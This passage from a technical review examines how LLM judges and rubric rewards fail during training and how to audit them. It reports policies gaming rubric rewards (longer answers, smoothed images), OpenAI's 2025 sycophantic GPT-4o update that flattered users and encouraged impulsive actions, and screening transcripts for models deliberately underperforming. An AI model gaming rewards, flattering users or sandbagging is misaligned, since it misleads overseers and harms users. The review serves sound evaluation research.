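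The evidence that this imbalance lowers quality is correlational. When a policy's answers to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims. The panel's scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same share of its claims is false. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once and did not test a more balanced rubric.

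*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test by adding one criterion to every medical rubric, which requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. With protocol-level rubrics, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. This suggests that missing criteria and the way the reward combines criteria both matter. However, the improvement is less surprising because the new criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used in the test.

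Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Within each run, the difference tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking and the panel's score stopped improving in the middle of training, while the judge's own reward kept rising.

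### A falling fail rate in virtual try-on

A judge that fails fewer criteria over time may be missing faults, or the outputs may be getting better. Both seem to have happened in a study of virtual try-on, in which an image model edits a photo to show a person wearing a different garment. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained such a model with GRPO, and GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of photos and marked the results. The share of criteria it failed changed as follows:

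| Training steps | Criteria failed |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 11% |
| 6–19 | 14% |
| Around 40, when the reward peaked | 3% |
| Around 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Error counts reported by Ikezogwo and colleagues suggest that image quality changed during training, although they conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. GPT-5 listed the errors in test images, counting a major error as five minor ones. For garments photographed flat, the average count was 6.02 before training, 5.06 at step 40 and 5.60 at step 60. The images therefore improved and then got worse, in line with the judge's fail rate. In the medical studies, by contrast, the stronger judge's scores fell while the reward rose.

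But a 16% fall in errors is small compared with the drop in the fail rate to 3%, so the rubrics probably missed many of the remaining faults. In one example, 19 of the 37 criteria were generic checks for faults such as blurred backgrounds or duplicated limbs, and all eight images passed them. The model also learned to smooth away garment patterns, perhaps because smooth images pass more criteria. Some of the variation in the fail rate may be due to chance, since each training step used only three pairs of photos.

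### Counting errors instead

Ikezogwo and colleagues argue that it is easier to list what is wrong with an image than what a good one must contain, because a garment can hang correctly in many ways. They tested two rewards based on errors. In explicit counting, the judge lists the errors and a formula turns the list into a reward. In implicit counting, it considers the errors without listing them all and gives five scores, for aspects such as realism and lighting. The table shows the average error count after 60 training steps, so lower is better:

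| Reward | Garment photographed flat | Garment worn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Explicitly counting errors failed because the judge listed them inconsistently. In one group of eight images meant to show a long-sleeved dress, the judge found no errors in an image without sleeves and gave that image a perfect reward. An image with the correct sleeves got a lower reward because the judge listed two small flaws. The error counts in that group ranged from 0 to 17.

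Implicit counting did best, but its lead over a single overall score was small. The measure in the table also counts errors, which could favor a reward based on errors. However, implicit counting also beat the rubric reward on the other measures, including a rubric score, and when a Qwen model judged the images. In a test of the measure rather than the trained models, using 25 sets of images, choosing the image with the lowest error count matched people's first choice 60% of the time, compared with 30% for rubric scores.

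The study does not show whether error counting would work for text. An image model must produce a complete picture, but a language model could avoid errors by saying very little. A reward for text would therefore still need some criteria that check for what the answer should include.

### What pass/fail verdicts cannot show

Even a judge that applies every criterion consistently loses information when it reports only pass or fail. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) assumes that the judge has an unreported score for each criterion and passes an answer if that score is above a fixed cutoff. Raising the scores that are already above the cutoff and lowering those below it then changes no verdict.

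Suppose the cutoff is 6, and a policy's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling each score's distance from 6 turns a 5 into a 4 and a 7 into an 8. The mean falls to 4 and the standard deviation rises to 2, but every answer stays on the same side of the cutoff. Adding a second cutoff at 4, which separates "partly met" from "not met", reveals the change:

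| Grade | Original scores | Stretched scores |
|---|---|---|
| Met (above 6) | 16% | 16% |
| Partly met (4 to 6) | 68% | 34% |
| Not met (below 4) | 16% | 50% |

Cole proves that a third grade always removes this ambiguity if the scores follow bell curves, jointly across criteria, and the cutoffs stay fixed. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the cutoffs, and let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from the mean in standard deviations, which follow from the share of answers below each cutoff. The standard deviation is then

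σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

In the example, z₁ and z₂ are −1 and 1 for the original scores, so σ is 1. For the stretched scores they are 0 and 1, so σ is 2. With only one cutoff, many combinations of mean and standard deviation fit the same pass rate. If the scores do not follow bell curves, a third grade still reveals some changes, but it can miss others that only move scores within a grade.

More grades cannot help separate style from quality when both raise the criteria's scores in the same proportions. In Cole's model, each criterion's score depends partly on the answer's general quality, with a sensitivity λ. If general quality rises by one point, a criterion with a λ of 0.8 rises by 0.8 and one with a λ of 0.6 rises by 0.6. A confident or flattering style that raised the scores by the same amounts would be indistinguishable from a real improvement, even if the judge reported exact scores.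 This seems more likely with a judge that merges its criteria into one general impression.

### Tests on mathematics, science and medicine

Cole tested the theory with Qwen3-4B policies trained on MATH (mathematics problems), SciBench (college science problems) and HealthBench. Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria, or four for HealthBench. Cole then fitted a statistical model to the MATH and SciBench grades and used it to stretch the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5.

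As the theory guarantees, none of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail results. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions of grades before and after the stretch, which a developer would have to estimate.

Cole also constructed a case in which all the criteria move together. Two hypothetical policies for MATH had the same distribution over all 2,187 possible combinations of grades, so no test based on the grades alone could tell them apart. The model nevertheless predicted that their accuracy would differ by 18 percentage points.

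To check whether real training follows the model, Cole compared its predictions of later grades with the assumption that nothing would change. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of answers at each grade:

| Dataset | Cole's model | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.119 | 0.322 |
| SciBench | 0.076 | 0.314 |
| HealthBench | 0.142 | 0.106 |

The model was only approximately right on MATH and SciBench, and on HealthBench it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical criteria may change separately instead of following overall quality. The theory is therefore least reliable on the kind of task where the medical studies found judges increasingly disagreeing. The cutoffs also drifted during training on MATH and SciBench, which weakens the guarantee for three grades.

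Cole found no natural case in which quality fell while the grades changed exactly as they would with a real improvement. Ten policies trained to favor presentation over sound reasoning all produced grades that did not fit the model of general improvement. Four searches through existing answers also found no such case. One raised the reward while lowering accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, just short of the 5-point loss that Cole required, and another stopped before checking accuracy. These searches were too limited to show that training never produces such a case.

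Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and checking improvements against outside evidence, such as known answers or another judge. But extra grades do not necessarily produce a better policy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, replacing each group's pass/fail verdict with four grades left appropriateness almost unchanged (36.3 compared with 36.8).

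## Checking and maintaining evaluators in use

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model got through the company's checks.

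The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

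A change in weights is enough to cause the problem in this account, which does not describe a reward model that stopped telling responses apart. Thumbs data may still separate responses that users like from ones they dislike. Suppose the primary reward is 2 points higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 3 points higher for the flattering answer. If the thumbs reward is added at half weight, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points. At full weight, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, so the sum ranks the two answers the wrong way round even though each reward separates them as well as before.

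The release tests, however, did fail to tell sycophantic models from others. None measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could score as well as its predecessor or better.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports progress in reducing sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. Training therefore optimizes this score too, so a release test needs a different scorer or human labels.

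### Fresh labels from the current policy

The most direct check is to have people label the policy's current responses and measure how well the evaluator separates the good ones from the bad. This reveals losses that an old test set would miss, because the policy's responses have changed since the set was built. The sample should include several responses per prompt, since a high overall correlation with human labels can hide poor ranking of responses to the same prompt. Developers can also use the labels to retrain the evaluator.

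Fresh labels help only if they record the property the evaluator is meant to judge. OpenAI's fresh thumbs-up and thumbs-down data recorded users' approval instead. Random samples also often miss rare faults. If one response in 1,000 has a fault, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. Teams can partly make up for this by also labelling the highest-scoring responses, where errors do the most damage in training.

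### Pairs with a known answer

Some tests need few or no new labels. A judge should declare a tie between two identical answers, but not between a good answer and a clearly worse one. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) combines these two tests. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

They took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2. For each prompt, the judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy of itself and with a rejected answer of similar length. The judges used either a neutral prompt or a stricter one:

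| Judge and prompt | Identical pairs with a winner (of 102) | Preferred answer chosen (of 204) | Tie | Rejected answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

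Testing a judge on identical pairs shows whether it invents preferences, but a judge that always declares a tie would also pass. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 made no mistakes on identical pairs but declared a tie on a third of the unequal pairs. When it chose a winner, it was right 88% of the time, up from 83% under the neutral prompt. The strict prompt made it more cautious, which is an improvement only if a wrong choice is much worse than a tie.

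A small test cannot prove that a failure rate is zero. Even with no failures in 102 pairs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 2.9%. With two failures, as for GPT-OSS, the limit is 6.0%, above the 5% that Usami and colleagues allow. The 102 pairs are therefore too few to rule out a problem with GPT-OSS, but they don't show that it has one.

Identical text is also an unusually easy case. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. But when it compared differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, it chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped for 58 of 60 pairs. Developers therefore need test pairs that differ in wording but not in quality.

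An evaluator can do well on average and still do badly on one category of prompts. In a larger test with 485 prompts, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict prompt chose the preferred answer in 79.7% of comparisons, enough to pass. It did so in only 37.7% of comparisons on prompts that test precise instruction following, compared with 87.6% on all the others.

Pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality are worth including in tests of a judge, because some judges fail even on these. The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports that automatic evaluators sometimes failed to distinguish correct answers from obviously wrong ones, and often rated nearly nonsensical answers highly if they were semantically similar to sensible ones. A judge that passes such a test may still miss subtle differences. To test for those, developers can change one quality of an answer at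 a time.

### Agreement corrected for chance

A team with human labels usually reports how often the judge agrees with those labels. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and compared this raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognize objectively correct answers, and 10 points on RewardBench.

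Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between a judge's 85% raw agreement with people on MT-Bench and its kappa of 0.48, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If it does, and if the three outcomes (A, B or a tie) are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge agrees with people on only about 65% of all pairs. Much of the gap would then come from judges' trouble with ties.

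The choice of benchmark matters as much as the correction. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench they score 0.309 and 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. A team that checked only MT-Bench could therefore pick a judge that is poor at recognizing correct answers.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so it can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. And it cannot reveal errors that the judge shares with the people who wrote the labels.

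### Item response theory

Educational testers use item response theory to work out how well each exam question separates strong students from weak ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the same idea to judges. It assumes that each response has an unobserved quality θ, and that the probability of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

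The threshold β_k is the quality θ at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination parameter α measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α is 3, a response one unit below the threshold (θ − β_k = −1) has a 5% chance of scoring k or more, and a response one unit above it has a 95% chance. If α is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the score hardly separates the two responses.

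The researchers gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, and copies with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but all four share the same θ for each response. Judges use different parts of the scale, which makes their α values hard to compare, so the paper relies on two other measures. One is how much the judge's measurements vary between prompt versions. The other is marginal reliability:

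ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average estimation error)

The paper requires variation below 10% and ρ above 0.7. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. For the fluency of news summaries, for example, GPT-4o's variation was 6% and GPT-4o-mini's was 60%.

This method can find a judge that is sensitive to trivial changes in its prompt without human labels. But it estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewards length would have a high α and a high ρ, and θ would measure length. Something like this may have happened with judges of edited images. Their ρ for visual quality was between 0.80 and 0.94, yet their estimates of quality levelled off or fell as human ratings rose.

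Like internal consistency, ρ depends on the set of responses. If the variance of quality is 0.9 and the average error is 0.1, ρ is 0.9. If the responses are more similar, with a variance of 0.1, and the error is the same, ρ is 0.5. Zhu therefore objects to the paper's claim that a low ρ shows that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge.

### Monitoring scores without labels

In daily use, most of an evaluator's scores have no labels to compare them with. A team can still track the mean, the spread, the tie rate and the share of unreadable verdicts. These statistics quickly reveal saturation or a broken output format, but not whether a rising mean reflects better responses.

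Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any number of judges. Leaving aside constant differences between judges, each score is the response's quality plus the judge's error:

score = q + e

Adding any quantity h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, because (q + h) + (e − h) = q + e. If all scores rise by half a point, quality may have risen by half a point, or all the judges may have started to overrate the responses by that much. Comparing the judges with one another cannot show which happened, because they agree equally well in both cases.

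Rescoring a stored set of old responses narrows down the cause of a change in scores. If the old responses now get different scores, something in the evaluator has changed. If their scores are the same and new responses still score higher, either the policy has improved or it has learned to write responses that the evaluator overrates. Only labels or another outside check can show which.

### Replacing the judge

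Developers often replace a judge with a newer or larger model. This can change the scores even when the responses stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of labelled judgments.

Only two of 18 upgrades from one model to the next brought a statistically significant gain, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. None of the MiniMax upgrades did. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on the adversarial benchmark LLMBar but fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.9%, on PandaLM, a set of ordinary comparisons. Some real gains may have been too small to detect, but developers can't assume a new version is better without testing it.

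Usami and colleagues count the prompt template, rubric, sampling settings, output parser and serving software as parts of a judge, along with the model, and treat a change in any of them as creating a new judge. In one of their tests, a third of the output was invalid because the model wrapped 211 of 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the parser did not accept. Yang and colleagues ran debates between judges using software that recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The software did not log how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.

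Teams should fix the exact version of every component, which is easiest with downloaded weights. A company that hosts a model can update it without changing its public name, as *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) warns about its own evaluator. The paper records the model identifier, provider, date, prompt, random seed and sampling settings, which makes a later change easier to trace but does not prevent one.

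When a team has to replace a judge, it should score the same stored responses with both the old judge and the new one. Suppose the old judge gave model A an average of 7.8, and the new judge gives model B 8.3. B seems 0.5 points better. But if the new judge gives A's stored responses 8.2, the difference on its scale is only 0.1. The comparison shows how far the scores moved, but the team needs labels to find out which judge is more accurate. It also has to set any pass mark again.

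### Panels of judges

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel protects less against one judge's mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The equivalent number of independent votes is

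n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average error correlation. Here it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

A panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges.

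Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the result was similar on pairs from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to panels, since a team needs labels to identify the best judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of small open models with panels of leading ones. The number of independent votes in the table is for RewardBench 2, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of safety comparisons:

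| Panel | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority correct, RewardBench 2 | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Choosing judges from three companies did not make their errors independent. Adding the small models more than doubled the number of independent votes but did not produce the best panel on RewardBench 2, because the small models' votes were much less accurate. On the safety comparisons, where the models were closer in accuracy, the mixed panel did best, but it beat the next panel by only seven of 300 pairs.

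Treating every vote as separate evidence can also create false certainty. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs, each with ten votes. They found a significant difference in quality in 79% of the sets when they counted the 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

Asking the same judge several times helps even less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the errors in repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar were correlated at 0.94 or higher. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

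Ensembles still help when their members are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab give the error variance of an average of J equally noisy scores as σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), where σ² is the error variance of each score and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five reward models, the typical error falls by 40% when ρ is 0.2, but by only 4% when ρ is 0.9. Averaging makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's quirks, but leaves any weakness that all the models share. A panel is also a reasonable choice when a team does not know which judge is best. Disagreements within the panel can show which cases to send for human labelling, though unanimous verdicts need spot checks too.

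### Published protocols and laboratory practice

Several groups have turned such checks into protocols. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum of five steps:

1. Report kappa alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge is highly consistent, confirm that its position bias is low before calling it reliable.

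A judge can pass all five steps and still fail on the current policy's responses, because the protocol uses only public benchmarks.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides five reporting cards with 45 questions about the context, the criteria, the trials of different prompts and models, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. Teams record the model version and date of access, whether they tested validity and reliability, and how they plan to maintain or retire the judge. The cards do not set pass marks, so a team could fill in every card and still use a poor judge. Usami and colleagues likewise acknowledge that nobody has shown that their audit improves decisions in deployment.

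Laboratory documents from 2025 and early 2026 describe some similar steps, though they predate these protocols. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported safety results from LLM graders and introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance at the time of the GPT-4o update but had not yet added it to its deployment checks.

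According to an extract that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet looked for signs that the tested model was refusing or deliberately doing badly, and a researcher followed up the transcripts it flagged. Following up only flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate misses, a team would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If a sample of 100 contained no problems, the miss rate among unflagged transcripts would probably be below 3%.

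A grader may also share blind spots with the model it grades if both come from the same developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a later Anthropic model, noting that evaluators drawn largely from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

### A worked audit

Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 provides enough data to work through an audit. The judge read short science answers and decided whether each of ten claims was present. Zhu had built the answers from known claims and similar-looking distractors, so the correct verdicts were certain. The judge returned readable verdicts for 180 answers to 13 questions, which makes 1,800 verdicts. The published error rates imply these counts:

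| | Judge: present | Judge: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim present | 991 | 1 |
| Claim absent | 84 | 724 |

The judge was right in 95.3% of cases, and kappa is 0.90. It accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so nearly all its errors were too generous. For a judge with only two possible verdicts, the AUC is the average of the two rates of correct verdicts:

AUC = (0.999 + 0.896) / 2 = 0.95

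The judge's errors cluster by question, because a judge that misjudges one claim will tend to make the same mistake in every answer to that question. Zhu allowed for this by resampling whole questions, which gave intervals of 5.5% to 15.5% for false acceptances and 0.0% to 0.3% for false rejections. Combining their end points gives an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97. Treating the 1,800 verdicts as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.96, which is less than half as wide. With only 13 questions, even the wider interval is approximate. Halving its width would take about 52 questions, and adding more answers to the same 13 would help much less.

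The AUC also leaves out 30 of the original 210 answers (14%) because the judge's output for them was unreadable. Usami and colleagues would not certify a judge with more than 1% invalid output. If a team's software replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, the AUC would fall to about 0.88.

Small errors add up when the judge decides whether a whole answer passes. When an answer needed six of the ten claims to pass, the judge got 18 of the 180 decisions wrong, or 10%. A team planning to use the judge in training would also have to repeat the audit on its own policy's answers, which may be harder to judge than Zhu's constructed ones.

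Five of the 130 checklist lines account for 25 of the 85 mistakes. Rewriting those five lines could raise the AUC to about 0.96 if it eliminated all 25 mistakes. Because changing the checklist changes the judge, the team would have to confirm the gain on questions it had not used to find the faulty lines.
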